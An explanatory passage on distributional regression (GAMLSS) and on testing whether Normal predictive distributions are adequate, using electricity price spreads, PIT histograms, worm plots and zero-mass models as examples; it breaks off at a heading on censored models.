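# Choosing between Normal and skewed predictive distributions with distributional regression

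## Predictive distributions and distributional regression

A predictive distribution is the probability distribution that a forecaster issues for a value nobody has observed yet. Central banks, weather services and electricity traders use predictive distributions when the range of possible outcomes matters as much as the most likely one. The usual default is the Normal distribution, a symmetric bell curve with two parameters, a center and a spread. But many quantities are lopsided or produce extreme values far more often than a Normal distribution allows. For these, a forecaster may prefer a family of distributions (a set that shares one formula) with extra parameters for asymmetry and tail weight. Distributional regression can fit either kind. It lets every parameter of the distribution depend on explanatory variables, whereas ordinary regression lets only the mean depend on them. The best-known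 framework is GAMLSS (generalized additive models for location, scale and shape).

### Tomorrow's price spread

In Germany's day-ahead electricity market, participants bid around noon for every delivery period of the following day. A battery owner wants to buy in a cheap period, often midday, when solar output peaks, and sell in an expensive one, often the evening. The income depends on the spread, which is the evening price minus the midday price. Suppose the best single forecast of tomorrow's spread is €30 per megawatt-hour (MWh), and energy losses and battery wear cost €20 per MWh. The trade then looks worth making.

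The risk of a trade with a forecast spread of €30 depends on the uncertainty around that forecast. If the spread follows a Normal distribution with a standard deviation of €5, it has a 2% chance of falling short of the cost. With a standard deviation of €30, the chance is 37%, even though the point forecast is the same. For this reason, Weron and Maciejowska (2026) argue in *From electricity prices to profits* that volatile prices and uncertain generation make point forecasts insufficient for many trading decisions.

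Traders also use the predictive distribution to set the price limits in their orders. *Probabilistic Forecasting for Day-ahead Electricity Prices, Battery Trading Strategies* (Hirsch and Ziel, 2026) analyzes a popular strategy in which the maximum buying price is a level that the cheap hour's price has, say, a 90% chance of staying below, and the minimum selling price is a level that the expensive hour's price has a 90% chance of exceeding. If the two prices were independent, both orders would succeed on 81% of days. They are not independent, and Hirsch and Ziel object that the strategy ignores this. For example, if each hour's price has a standard deviation of €30 and the two prices have a correlation of 0.8, the spread between them has a standard deviation of €19, whereas assuming independence would give €42. One remedy is to forecast the spread itself, as *Forecasting the Intra-Day Spread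 Densities of Electricity Prices* (Abramova and Bunn, 2020) does for Germany.

### Density, quantiles, skewness and kurtosis

The density is the curve people draw when they sketch a distribution. The probability of a range of values is the area under the curve over that range, not the curve's height. A Normal density with mean €30 and standard deviation €20 peaks at 0.02 per euro, so the spread has about a 2% chance of falling in a one-euro band around €30.

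The cumulative distribution F(y) = P(Y ≤ y) gives the probability that the value is at or below a chosen level y. For example, the German electricity auction has priced quarter-hours instead of hours since October 2025, and SMARD's *Slight increase in generation and consumption* (2026), a bulletin of official market data, covers the 8,736 quarter-hours of the second quarter of 2026. The price was negative in 1,006 of them, above €100 in 5,168 and above €300 in 86, so the cumulative distribution was 11.5% just below zero, 40.8% at €100 and 99.0% at €300.

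Conversely, a quantile is the level that has a given probability below it. In the same data, the 99% quantile was just under €300, and the 50% quantile, or median, was above €100. The mean was €95.21, because low and negative prices pulled it below the median. Prices ranged from −€500 to €747.10.

Skewness measures how lopsided a distribution is. It is the average cubed deviation from the mean, divided by the cube of the standard deviation. For example, if the spread is €20 on nine days and €120 on a tenth, the mean and standard deviation are both €30. The deviations are −10 nine times and +90 once, so their cubes average 72,000. Dividing by 30³ = 27,000 gives a skewness of about 2.7. A positive value means a long right tail, and a negative value means a long left tail.

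Excess kurtosis measures the weight of the tails. It uses fourth powers instead of cubes and then subtracts 3, the value for a Normal distribution. For the same ten days it is 5.1. Symmetric data can also have heavy tails. For example, eight days at €30, one at −€70 and one at €130 have zero skewness and an excess kurtosis of 2. Both measures are zero for a Normal distribution. A Normal distribution with the mean and standard deviation of the first ten days gives a probability of about one in 740 for a spread of €120 or more, but such a spread occurred on one of those ten days.

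Skewness and kurtosis are both sensitive to outliers. In the first example, a single day supplies more than 99% of the sum of fourth powers, so one extreme price can greatly change the kurtosis of a whole sample. This sensitivity may affect the values that Abramova and Bunn report for German spreads between different pairs of hours, where skewness ranges from −8.31 to 7.85 and excess kurtosis from 3.8 to 140.

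### The pooled past and the next value

Those figures all describe past values pooled together, but a forecaster needs the distribution of the next value given what is known today. *Beyond Point Forecasts* (Besher, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) defines the predictive distribution as this conditional distribution and treats point forecasts, intervals and quantiles as summaries of it. The information known today can include forecasts of other variables, such as tomorrow's wind or demand.

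The pooled distribution depends heavily on the period pooled. Prices were negative in 573 of the 8,760 hours of 2025, or 6.5%, according to the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur (2026). The share was 2.0% in the first quarter of 2026, based on the counts in SMARD's *Net export of electricity in the first quarter*, and 11.5% in the second, as noted above.

The heatwave of 18 to 30 June 2026 shows how much conditioning can change the estimated probability of a high price. Prices exceeded €300 in 68 of its 1,248 quarter-hours (5.4%), compared with 18 of the 7,488 in the rest of the quarter (0.24%). The pooled figure of 1% is too low for the heatwave and too high for the rest of the quarter. Prices during the heatwave also varied by time of day, averaging €88.16 between 8am and 8pm and €174.32 overnight, after solar output had faded. A trader making a conditional forecast on 17 June would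 not have had these counts and could have used only a weather forecast and some knowledge of which power plants were out for maintenance.

Conditioning can also remove skewness. Suppose that prices are Normal with mean €20 and standard deviation €10 on the nine days in ten that are calm, and Normal with mean €80 and standard deviation €30 on the tenth, when supply is tight. The weather forecast reveals which kind of day is coming. The pooled prices have a skewness of 2.5 and an excess kurtosis of 7.7, yet the correct forecast for each day is a Normal distribution. A skewed histogram of past prices is therefore weak evidence that the forecast distribution should be skewed.

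### The GAMLSS equations

A GAMLSS starts from a family D for the target y. The family usually has up to four parameters, and each gets its own equation in the explanatory variables x₁, x₂ and so on:

y ~ D(μ, σ, ν, τ)

g₁(μ) = β₁₀ + s₁₁(x₁) + s₁₂(x₂) + …

g₂(σ) = β₂₀ + s₂₁(x₁) + s₂₂(x₂) + …

g₃(ν) = β₃₀ + s₃₁(x₁) + s₃₂(x₂) + …

g₄(τ) = β₄₀ + s₄₁(x₁) + s₄₂(x₂) + …

In most families μ (mu) sets the location, σ (sigma) sets the scale, and ν (nu) and τ (tau) set the shape. Each β with a zero in its subscript is a constant. Each s is the effect of one variable, either a straight line or a smooth curve whose shape the data determine. Software estimates all the equations together by maximum likelihood, usually with a penalty on curves that wiggle too much. A variable may appear in one equation and not another, and a parameter with no explanatory variables is constant. Stasinopoulos and Rigby (2007)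 remark in *Generalized Additive Models for Location Scale and Shape (GAMLSS) in R* that models seldom need explanatory variables for every parameter.

The functions g₁ to g₄ are link functions. They connect a sum that can take any value, positive or negative, to a parameter that may not. With the identity link the parameter equals the sum, so effects add. With a log link the parameter is the exponential of the sum. That keeps a standard deviation positive and makes effects multiply. A logit link confines a probability to the range between 0 and 1. Stasinopoulos and Rigby list default links for several dozen families, among them these five:

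| Family | μ | σ | ν | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | identity | log | none | none |
| Student's t (symmetric, heavy tails) | identity | log | log | none |
| Johnson SU (asymmetry and heavy tails) | identity | log | identity | log |
| Skew-t, type 1 (an asymmetric t) | identity | log | identity | log |
| Skew-t, type 3 (another asymmetric t) | identity | log | log | log |

The same letter can have different meanings in different rows. For example, ν controls the tails in Student's t but asymmetry in the Johnson SU.

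Ordinary regression is the simplest GAMLSS. It uses the Normal family with an identity link and linear effects for μ and a constant σ, so only the mean changes with the predictors. *Distributional Regression Models*, the opening chapter of a 2024 textbook on GAMLSS, illustrates this with the body mass index of 3,512 Dutch boys aged 10 to 20. The fitted mean is 10.87 + 0.577 × age, which gives 17.8 at age 12 and 21.3 at age 18. The line follows the trend well, but the values above it scatter more widely than those below. Unlike in the two-weather example, conditioning does not remove the skewness. For the full set of 7,294 boys, from infancy to age 22, the textbook models the mean as a smooth curve with each of three standard families, and none fits. The best of the three leaves 1.8% of boys below its 3% quantile and 4.2% above its 97% quantile. A four-parameter family, with every parameter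 a smooth function of age, fits nearly everywhere.

Back to the battery, with invented coefficients. Let x₁ be tomorrow's forecast midday solar output and x₂ the forecast evening wind output, both in units of 10 gigawatts (GW), and let the spread be Normal with

μ = 20 + 15x₁ − 10x₂

log σ = 2.5 + 0.3x₁ − 0.2x₂

On a dull, windy day with 10 GW of solar and 20 GW of wind, μ is €15 and log σ is 2.4, so σ is about €11. On a sunny, still day with 40 GW of solar and 5 GW of wind, μ is €75 and log σ is 3.6, so σ is about €37. Because of the log link, every extra 10 GW of solar multiplies σ by e^0.3, or about 1.35, at any level of wind. On the sunny day, the spread has a 6.6% chance of falling below the €20 cost. An ordinary regression with the same means and a fixed σ of €20 would put that chance at 0.3%, so letting σ vary raises the estimated risk more than twentyfold, even though the distribution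 is still Normal.

Klein (2023), in *Distributional Regression for Data Analysis*, fits a model of this form to a weight-for-height score for about 1,500 children in the Nigerian state of Kano, with sex and age as explanatory variables. Letting σ vary lowered the Akaike information criterion from 5,462 to 5,428; lower values are better, and the criterion penalizes each extra parameter. The version with constant σ understated the risk of severe malnutrition in children under ten months and overstated it in those over forty months. Errors like these can be mistaken for a failure of the Normal shape when the scale equation is at fault, so a fair comparison with a skewed family also lets σ vary in the Normal model.

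### Where the framework came from

GAMLSS grew out of attempts to relax the linear model's assumptions one at a time. In 1972 Nelder and Wedderburn introduced generalized linear models, which allow any distribution in the exponential family, such as the Poisson or gamma, in place of the Normal and apply a link function to the mean. Only the mean has its own equation, and the variance follows from the mean by a fixed rule. In a gamma model, for instance, doubling the mean quadruples the variance. Hastie and Tibshirani's generalized additive models, from the 1980s, allowed smooth curves in place of straight lines but kept the same distributions. In 1987 Aitkin gave the Normal's variance its own equation, as in the battery example.

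*Generalized additive models for location, scale and shape* (Rigby and Stasinopoulos, 2005) dropped both remaining restrictions, so the target may follow a very general range of families, including highly skewed and heavy-tailed ones, and every parameter may have an equation. The model assumes that observations are independent once the parameters are known, so a time-series forecaster has to include any dependence on past values in the equations, for example by using yesterday's value as an explanatory variable.

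*Regularized Regression by Composition* (2026) notes that the method has since spread from epidemiology to econometrics, and that its main limitation is that the analyst must specify the distribution family. Klein adds that the same type of distribution must then be used for every observation, which can be too restrictive. Definitions of distributional regression vary. Klein counts GAMLSS as one of several kinds, while Besher and colleagues use the term only for quantile regression and similar methods, and classify single-family forecasts separately.

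### Training, validation and test data

A four-parameter family that contains the Normal as a special case can always fit past data at least as well as the Normal does, so a fair comparison needs data not used in the fit. Forecasters commonly split their data into three parts, using the training data to estimate the coefficients, the validation data to choose among families and explanatory variables, and the test data for a final comparison. With time series, the parts must be in chronological order, because a random split would train the model on days after the ones it has to forecast. Abramova and Bunn used 60% of their data for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. The terms vary between papers, and Weron and Maciejowska use "validation period" for the three years on which they compare their forecasts.

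A rolling window imitates a forecaster's daily routine. Abramova and Bunn use a window of 1,534 days. They fit the model to days 1 to 1,534 and forecast day 1,535, then move the window forward one day, refit the model and forecast day 1,536. They produce 383 forecasts this way. Weron and Maciejowska refit every day on a window of 364 days and use only information available at 11am on the day before delivery, so their coal and gas prices date from two days before delivery.

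They also warn against judging risk by in-sample errors, the model's errors on the days used to fit it. These are too small because the coefficients were chosen to fit those days. Their price equation has 17 coefficients for each hour. In an ordinary regression of that size fitted to 364 days, the typical in-sample error is, by standard theory, about 5% smaller than the typical error on a new day, even if the market never changes. Extra equations for scale and shape add coefficients and tend to widen the gap.

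The length of the window is a compromise, which is harder to make with skewed families because their parameters for asymmetry and tail weight depend heavily on extreme days. A window of 364 days contains on average fewer than four days from the most extreme 1%, while a window of 1,534 days contains about fifteen. But the longer window also keeps four-year-old prices in the fit. In Germany, a window of that length ending in 2025 would still have included much of the turmoil that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

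## Testing whether a Normal forecast is adequate

A test of the Normal should start with the best Normal model available, with both the mean and the spread depending on explanatory variables, as in the battery example. The forecaster then predicts each new day from a rolling window and converts each outcome into a quantile residual. For a Normal forecast, this is the forecast error divided by the forecast standard deviation. If the forecasts are right, the residuals behave like independent draws from a Normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

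In-sample residuals cannot replace residuals from new days. When the σ equation has a log link and a constant, maximum likelihood without a penalty makes the average squared standardized residual exactly one in sample, even if the forecast spread is too narrow for new days.

### Why the raw histogram is not enough

Pooled outcomes can have heavy tails even when a Normal forecast is correct every day. Suppose the target is Normal with mean 0 every day, with a standard deviation of 1 on 80% of days and 3 on the other 20%, and a storm warning identifies the volatile days. The pooled variance is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 9 = 2.6. The fourth power of a mean-zero Normal variable averages three times its squared variance, so the pooled average is 3 × (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 81) = 51. Dividing by 2.6² gives a kurtosis of about 7.5, which is an excess kurtosis of about 4.5. The pooled histogram has a sharp peak and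 long tails, but no other family can improve on a Normal forecast with the right standard deviation for each day.

If a forecaster ignored the storm warning and used a fixed standard deviation of 1.61 (the square root of 2.6), the outcomes would appear heavy-tailed. The 50% interval would cover 64% of outcomes and the 95% interval 94%. But the 95% interval would cover 99.8% of outcomes on calm days and 71% on volatile ones, so the problem is in the σ equation. The later comparisons on gas prices and stock returns examine how often a changing spread is enough in practice.

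Pooled measures of shape have other uses, such as finding the series on which forecasts are most biased. *Beyond Model Ranking* (Nie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does this by sorting retail sales series by skewness (low below 1, moderate from 1 to 4, high from 4) and by share of zeros. On this skewness scale, the two-weather prices described earlier would count as moderately skewed, although they need no skewed forecast. A large share of exact zeros, however, rules out a Normal forecast without further testing.

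### What the Normal misstates

Now suppose that the conditional distribution itself has heavy tails. It is a Student's t with 4 degrees of freedom, scaled to a variance of 1. (Fewer degrees of freedom mean heavier tails.) The forecaster issues a Normal with the correct mean and variance.

| Central interval of the Normal forecast | Outcomes inside it |
|---|---|
| 50% | 60.6% |
| 80% | 85.6% |
| 90% | 91.9% |
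| 95% | 95.0% |
| 99% | 97.8% |
| ±4 standard deviations (99.994%) | 99.52% |

The Normal forecast is too wide in the middle and too narrow in the far tails. The two errors cancel at the 95% interval, so a forecaster who checks only that interval will miss both. Outcomes beyond four standard deviations are about 76 times as common as the Normal forecast implies. In daily data, they occur about once in seven months instead of once in 43 years.

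For the battery owner with a forecast spread of €30, a standard deviation of €20 and a cost of €20, the Normal distribution overstates the chance of a loss, giving 31% when the true chance is 26%. It greatly understates the chance of a disastrous spread below −€50, giving 0.003% when the true chance is 0.24%.

Skewness affects the two tails in opposite ways. A gamma distribution with a skewness of 1, shifted and scaled to mean 0 and variance 1, has no outcomes below −2, where the Normal puts 2.3% of its probability. Above +3 it has 1.0%, nearly eight times the Normal's figure. The Normal's 95% interval still covers 95.5% of outcomes, but almost all the misses are above it. A forecaster should therefore count the misses above and below the interval separately.

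A continuous distribution, whether Normal or skewed, cannot account for exact zeros in the data because it gives every single value a probability of zero. Suppose that demand for a spare part is zero on 30% of days and the forecast is Normal with mean 2 and standard deviation 2. The forecast gives a 16% probability to negative demand, which is impossible, and no probability to a demand of exactly zero. A more flexible continuous distribution can put more probability near zero, but only a forecast with a point mass at zero can give 30% to zero itself. The next section covers such forecasts.

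### The probability integral transform

The probability integral transform, or PIT, replaces each outcome y with u = F(y), the probability that the forecast gave to values at or below y. For example, if the forecast is Normal with mean €30 and standard deviation €20 and the spread is €50, u is 0.84. When a continuous forecast is correct, 10% of outcomes fall below its 10% quantile, 20% below its 20% quantile and so on, so the values of u are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. *Two-stage residual learning for calibrated uncertainty in solar irradiance forecasts* (November 2026) calls this uniformity the standard diagnostic for a calibrated forecast.

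To draw a PIT histogram, the forecaster divides the range from 0 to 1 into equal bins and counts the values in each. The solar study uses 1,000 bins, but Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, find 10 or 20 generally adequate. The height of the histogram has an exact meaning, which Diebold, Gunther and Tay (1997), in *Evaluating Density Forecasts*, derive. If p is the forecast density and f the true one, the density of the PIT at u is

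q(u) = f(y) / p(y), where y is the forecast's quantile at level u.

A bar 30% taller than it should be therefore means that outcomes in that part of the forecast are 30% more common than forecast.

With 20 bins, each should hold 5% of the values. In the Student's t example, the two central bins hold 6.6% each, the bins next to the ends 3.2% and the end bins 4.0%. The end bins hold more than their neighbors but still less than 5%, because each covers all outcomes beyond 1.64 standard deviations, moderate as well as extreme. With 100 bins, the excess of extreme outcomes becomes visible, as each end bin holds 1.5% instead of 1%.

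The same histogram also shows interval coverage. The middle 10 of 20 bins make up the central 50% interval, and the middle 18 make up the 90% interval. Gneiting and colleagues evaluated 5,136 two-hour-ahead forecasts of wind speed at a wind farm on the border of Oregon and Washington. They included Normal forecasts from an autoregression, a model that predicts from recent values. Its 50% intervals contained 55.6% of the observed wind speeds, and its 90% intervals contained 90.4%. Coverage would be almost the same, 56.0% and 90.9%, if the true distribution were a Student's t with 6 degrees of freedom. But the spread of a standard autoregression's forecasts does not respond to current conditions, so these two figures are not enough to distinguish heavy tails from a changing spread.

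A quantile residual is the PIT value converted to the Normal scale, r = Φ⁻¹(u), where Φ is the standard Normal cumulative distribution. Dunn and Smyth (1996), in *Randomized Quantile Residuals*, recommend this scale because most people are used to reading Normal variation, and because a bounded scale makes it hard to tell a large residual from an outlier. For example, PIT values of 0.99997 and 0.9999999 look the same on a histogram, but the residuals are 4.0 and 5.2. The same calculation works for any distribution family, so a forecaster can compare the residuals of a Normal model directly with those of a Johnson SU.

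### Worm plots and the pattern each fault leaves

A worm plot shows how far the quantile residuals depart from a Normal distribution, separately for different ranges of an explanatory variable. Within each range, the forecaster sorts the n residuals, pairs the i-th smallest with the Normal quantile Φ⁻¹((i − ½)/n), and plots the residual minus the quantile against the quantile. For example, the smallest of 100 residuals should be about −2.58, so if it is −3.2, the leftmost point of the worm has a height of −0.62. If the model fits well, the worms are flat and close to zero.

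The worm patterns below follow *Worm plot to diagnose fit in quantile regression* (van Buuren, 2007), which used the plots to check growth charts for Dutch boys.

| Fault in the forecast | PIT histogram | Worm plot | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean too low | Rises to the right | Passes above the origin | Too many misses above |
| Spread too small | U-shaped | Slopes upward | Too low at every level |
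| Spread too large | Hump in the middle | Slopes downward | Too high at every level |
| Truth skewed to the right, forecast symmetric | Lowest bin thin, next few crowded, upper bins thin except the last | U-shaped | Misses mostly above |
| Tails too light | Hump in the middle, ends turned up | S-shaped, left end down and right end up | Too high at 50%, too low at 99% |

In the Student's t example, the worm is at −0.32 at the Normal's 1% quantile, +0.15 at the 25% quantile, −0.15 at the 75% quantile and +0.32 at the 99% quantile.

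Worms can also be too flat. Van Buuren fitted a very flexible model to the heights of 7,482 boys and found fewer than 1% of the points outside the 95% confidence bands, when about 5% would be expected by chance. The model was partly fitting noise, and its curves would probably have looked different in a new sample.

Formal tests can supplement the plots, but each detects only particular faults. The Berkowitz test, as *Neural Lévy SDE for State-Dependent Risk and Density Forecasting* (2025) applies it, checks whether the quantile residuals have mean 0, variance 1 and no correlation from one day to the next. A Normal forecast with the right mean and variance meets all three conditions in the Student's t example, so this test is unsuitable for detecting heavy tails. The Jarque-Bera test measures skewness and excess kurtosis instead. The R package gamlss, by Rigby and Stasinopoulos, has a graphical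 version, the bucket plot, which compares the skewness and kurtosis of the residuals with those of resampled data.

### Faults that pooled residuals hide

Pooled residuals can look fine even when the forecasts are wrong. Van Buuren fits a straight line to data that follow a sine curve. Half the points lie above the line and half below, and the pooled plot shows no problem. But the worms for separate ranges of the explanatory variable lie well above or below zero.

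The order of the residuals matters too. Diebold and colleagues simulated 8,000 values of a series whose variance changes over time and whose shocks follow Student's t with 6 degrees of freedom, and tested four forecasting methods on the last 4,000:

- A standard Normal with a fixed spread failed both checks. The histogram was far from flat, and the squared PIT deviations were strongly correlated over time.
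- The pooled distribution of the first 4,000 values gave an almost perfect histogram, but the squares remained strongly correlated. The method was too confident in turbulent periods and too cautious in calm ones.
- A Normal with a changing variance removed the correlation but left a hump in the middle of the histogram and slight peaks at the ends.
- A Student's t with a changing variance passed both checks, with an estimated 6.2 degrees of freedom.

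The residuals from the Normal model with changing variance had no remaining link with time, but their distribution had the wrong shape. This pattern justifies using a new distribution family. The gamlss package helps check for links with time by plotting the autocorrelations of the residuals and of their squares, cubes and fourth powers.

A U-shaped histogram usually suggests that the forecast spread is too small, but an error in the mean equation can also cause one. Suppose the target is Normal with mean 0.5x and standard deviation 1, x has mean 0 and standard deviation 2, and the forecaster uses x itself as the mean, with the correct standard deviation of 1. The errors have a variance of 1 + 0.25 × 4 = 2, so the histogram is U-shaped. Widening the forecast standard deviation to 1.41 makes the histogram exactly flat, but when x is 4, the forecast is still centered on 4 instead of 2. *Are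 we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?* (2025) describes a similar case, in which forecasts already varied too much overall. Widening them flattened the histogram but increased the excess variance.

Skewness can also resemble other faults. *Trustworthy Predictive Distributions for Tail Events with Semiparametric Diagnostic Transport Maps* (2026) estimates how the distribution of PIT values changes with the explanatory variables. In one of its examples, the true distribution is skewed to the right, but the plot looks like the result of a biased mean and too small a spread. It therefore makes sense to improve the μ and σ equations first and to attribute to the choice of family only the miscalibration that remains in every group.

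A flat histogram does not guarantee a good forecast. Gneiting and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes, each drawn from a Normal distribution with variance 1 and a mean that itself varied with variance 1. A forecaster who knew each mean issued 90% intervals that were 3.29 wide and covered 90.0% of outcomes. A forecaster who ignored the means and always issued the same Normal with variance 2 had intervals that were 4.65 wide and covered 90.7%. Both had flat histograms. In *Hierarchies of Calibration*, Resin, Yang and Gneiting (2026) recommend combining several calibration checks, because the strictest kind of calibration, in which outcomes follow each forecast distribution whenever it is issued, is hard to test. Proper scores, discussed later, reward narrower forecasts as well as calibration.

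### Randomized residuals for targets with zeros

When a forecast has a zero mass, its cumulative distribution jumps at zero and the plain PIT is no longer uniform, even for a correct forecast. Suppose that the forecast gives 30% to exactly zero and nothing to negative values. Then every zero gets u = 0.3, and no outcome ever gets a smaller value. The solution is to spread the zeros evenly over the jump:

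u = F(0−) + V × [F(0) − F(0−)]

Here F(0−) is the probability of a value strictly below zero, and V is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 for each zero. In the example, u falls randomly between 0 and 0.3. A u of 0.12 gives a residual of −1.17, and a u of 0.27 gives −0.61. Nonzero outcomes keep their ordinary PIT.

If the forecast is right, the randomized residuals are again standard Normal, apart from errors in the estimated coefficients. If the forecast probability of a zero is 0.3 but zeros occur on 45% of days, the PIT histogram is 1.5 times as tall below 0.3 as it should be. A plain Normal forecast has no jump at zero, so randomizing doesn't change its residuals. With the spare-part forecast above, every zero therefore gives a residual of exactly −1, and the histogram of residuals has a spike there.

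Dunn and Smyth demonstrated the benefit of randomization by simulating 60 counts between 0 and 3 and fitting a model that left out a quadratic effect. Conventional residuals fell on four parallel curves, one for each possible count, which hid the mistake. The randomized residuals showed the quadratic pattern clearly. The random draws change the plot a little each time, so Dunn and Smyth advise drawing four versions and ignoring any pattern that does not appear in all of them. Resin and colleagues list several variants of the PIT that avoid random numbers.

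### How much data a tail problem needs

Abramova and Bunn used 383 test forecasts of German price spreads, which is a useful reference sample size. If the true distribution were Student's t with 4 degrees of freedom, a sample of that size would contain on average 1.8 outcomes beyond four standard deviations, with a 16% chance of containing none. Under the same distribution, it would take about 620 forecasts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Under a Normal, the chance of seeing even one in 383 is only 2.4%, so a single such outcome is a reason to doubt the Normal, provided that it is not a data error.

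Checking the coverage of the 50% interval detects the misfit with fewer forecasts than checking the 95% or 99% interval. With about 170 independent forecasts, a test at the 5% significance level has an 80% chance of detecting that the 50% interval covers 61% of outcomes. The 99% interval covers 97.8%, and detecting this with the same probability takes roughly 700 forecasts. For the 95% interval, no realistic number is enough. The 50% interval could also cover too much because σ is too large, but then the 95% interval would too.

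Histograms need more data than a single coverage figure. With 383 forecasts and 20 bins, each bin should hold about 19 values, and counts from 11 to 27 could easily occur by chance. The central bins in the Student's t example would hold about 25, which is within that range. With 4,000 forecasts, they would hold about 265 where 200 were expected, well outside the range of chance. Splitting the residuals by season or by wind output leaves fewer values in each histogram. *Goodness of Fit of Probabilistic Regression Models*, a guide to the R package topmodels, points out that errors in the estimated coefficients cause small departures even when the model is good.

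Residual checks can show that the tails are too heavy for a Normal long before there is enough data to tell how heavy they are and choose a replacement. Heyde and Kou (2004) explain why it takes particularly large samples to distinguish tails that shrink exponentially from tails that shrink as a power of the distance from the center, as those of Student's t do. For example, the chance of an outcome more than three standard deviations from the mean is 1.3% for a t with 4 degrees of freedom and 1.4% for a double exponential with the same variance. Beyond eight standard deviations, the chance is one in 2,900 for the t and one in 82,000 for the double exponential, but even the t produces such an outcome only about once in eight years of daily data.

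### When the Normal is good enough

A Normal model can estimate the mean and variance correctly even when the errors are not Normal. Apart from a constant, the logarithm of the Normal density is

−log σ − (y − μ)² / (2σ²)

Maximum likelihood estimates are the coefficients at which the slopes of this expression average zero. The slope with respect to μ is (y − μ)/σ², which averages zero when μ is the true mean. The slope with respect to σ is [(y − μ)²/σ² − 1]/σ, which averages zero when μ is the true mean and σ² is the true variance. Neither condition involves skewness or kurtosis. Statisticians call this method quasi-maximum likelihood. *Quasi-maximum likelihood estimation and inference in dynamic models with time-varying covariances* (Bollerslev and Wooldridge, 1992) shows that it is generally consistent, meaning that the estimates approach the true values as the amount of data grows. This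 result requires the right equations for the mean and variance, and it covers only those two quantities, not the quantiles or tail probabilities that a forecaster reads off the fitted Normal.

The ordinary standard errors are wrong when the errors are not Normal, and Bollerslev and Wooldridge give formulas for robust ones. For example, if the errors follow a Student's t distribution with 6 degrees of freedom, the true standard error of the estimate of a constant σ is about 1.6 times the value from the Normal formula. With 4 degrees of freedom or fewer, the expected fourth power of the errors is infinite, so the usual robust formula for σ fails too.

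The Normal likelihood also uses data less efficiently than the likelihood of the correct family, as *Improved estimation of dynamic models of conditional means and variances* (2024) notes. If the data follow a t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom, the Normal likelihood needs about 43% more data to estimate a constant mean equally well. But unlike the correct likelihood, it does not require the forecaster to specify the whole distribution.

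Some decisions need only the mean, or only the mean and variance. A risk-neutral battery owner who must commit to both trades in advance will trade whenever the mean spread exceeds the cost. An investor who weighs average return against variance needs only those two numbers. Diebold and colleagues point out that two forecasts are equivalent to a user if they lead to the same action, so an error in the shape of the forecast distribution may not matter.

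Other decisions depend on one quantile, and whether the Normal is adequate then depends on the quantile's level. For a spread with mean €30 and standard deviation €20, the 2.5% quantile is −€9 under both the Normal and the t with 4 degrees of freedom. The 0.1% quantile is −€32 under the Normal and −€71 under the t. If the spread follows the t, a company that uses the Normal to set reserves for the worst day in a thousand will hold far too little.

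## Deciding how to model exact zeros

No continuous distribution, however skewed, can give exact zeros a positive probability, so a target with many zeros needs a forecast that does. The best way to add this probability, called a zero mass, depends on where the zeros come from.

### Where the zeros come from

| Origin of the zero | Example | Model | Probability of a zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happened | A dry day | Two-part | π, from its own equation |
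| The value was below a limit | Drizzle too light for the rain gauge | Censored | F*(limit) |
| Rounding | A gap of 0.3 seconds between trades, in data with whole seconds only | Rounded continuous | F*(0.5) |
| A count came out at zero | An item in stock that nobody bought | Poisson or negative binomial | f(0) |

F* is the cumulative distribution of the underlying value, and f(0) is the probability that a count distribution gives to zero.

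One dataset can contain several kinds of zero. *Double zero-inflated spatio-temporal modeling of daily precipitation under detection thresholds* (Marcen-Gutierrez, Castillo-Mateo and colleagues, 2026) studies spring rainfall at 70 gauges in Spain's Ebro basin. The gauges register nothing below 0.1 or 0.2 mm, so a zero can mean either a dry day or a day with too little rain to register. The probability of a zero is π + (1 − π)G(ε), where π is the probability of a truly dry day, G is the distribution of rain on wet days and ε is the gauge's threshold. At 13 of the gauges, the threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.2 mm during the 15 years of data, which would have produced more zeros even if the weather had stayed the same.

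The same researchers simulated 1,000 datasets with a 54% chance of rain, a mean of 3.9 mm on wet days and a threshold of 0.1 mm. With these settings, about 23% of wet days fall below the threshold and are recorded as zero. A standard model that treated every zero as a dry day estimated the chance of rain at about 42% and the wet-day mean at 5.0 mm, and its 95% intervals almost never contained the true values. A model that accounted for the threshold had almost no bias. The standard model's estimates still roughly match what the gauge will record, so it is good enough for forecasting one gauge's readings, but not for estimating true rainfall or for pooling gauges with different thresholds.

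Sometimes it is impossible to tell from the data why a value is zero. *Zero-Inflated Autoregressive Conditional Duration Model for Discrete Trade Durations with Excessive Zeros* (2018) describes this problem for the times between trades, where some zeros are true and others are small values rounded down. Neither a censored model nor a two-part model can separate the two kinds. Discarding the zeros distorts the estimated distribution whenever zeros and positive values are related.

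### Two-part models

A two-part model for a target that cannot be negative has one equation for the chance of a zero, usually a logistic regression, and a continuous distribution G for the positive values:

logit(π) = α₀ + α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + …

F(y) = π + (1 − π)G(y) for y ≥ 0

Common choices for G are the gamma and the inverse Gaussian. Stasinopoulos and Rigby (2025), in *Distributions for Generalized Additive Models for Location Scale and Shape*, provide versions of both with a point mass at zero, called ZAGA and ZAIG. The Johnson SU and the usual skew-t families extend below zero, so a forecaster would first have to cut off their negative part.

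Every quantile up to level π is zero. Above that, the quantile at level p is G⁻¹((p − π)/(1 − π)). For example, if a day has a 60% chance of staying dry, the 90% quantile of rainfall is the 75% quantile of wet-day amounts, because (0.9 − 0.6)/0.4 = 0.75.

The log score, which is also the quantity that maximum likelihood minimizes, splits into separate terms:

−log π if y = 0

−log(1 − π) − log g(y) if y > 0

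Here g is the density of the positive values. No term contains parameters of both π and g, so a forecaster can fit π and g separately if they share no coefficients. Two recent rainfall models instead each use one neural network to produce all the parameters. *High-resolution Calibrated Probabilistic Hourly Precipitation from a Deterministic Forecast* (2026) uses a mixture of two gamma distributions for g, one for light rain and one for heavy rain. *Six-hourly Probabilistic Precipitation Forecasts Created From Hourly Probabilities* (2026) uses three gammas and caps each observation's loss at 100 so that one extreme downpour cannot dominate training.

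### Censored models

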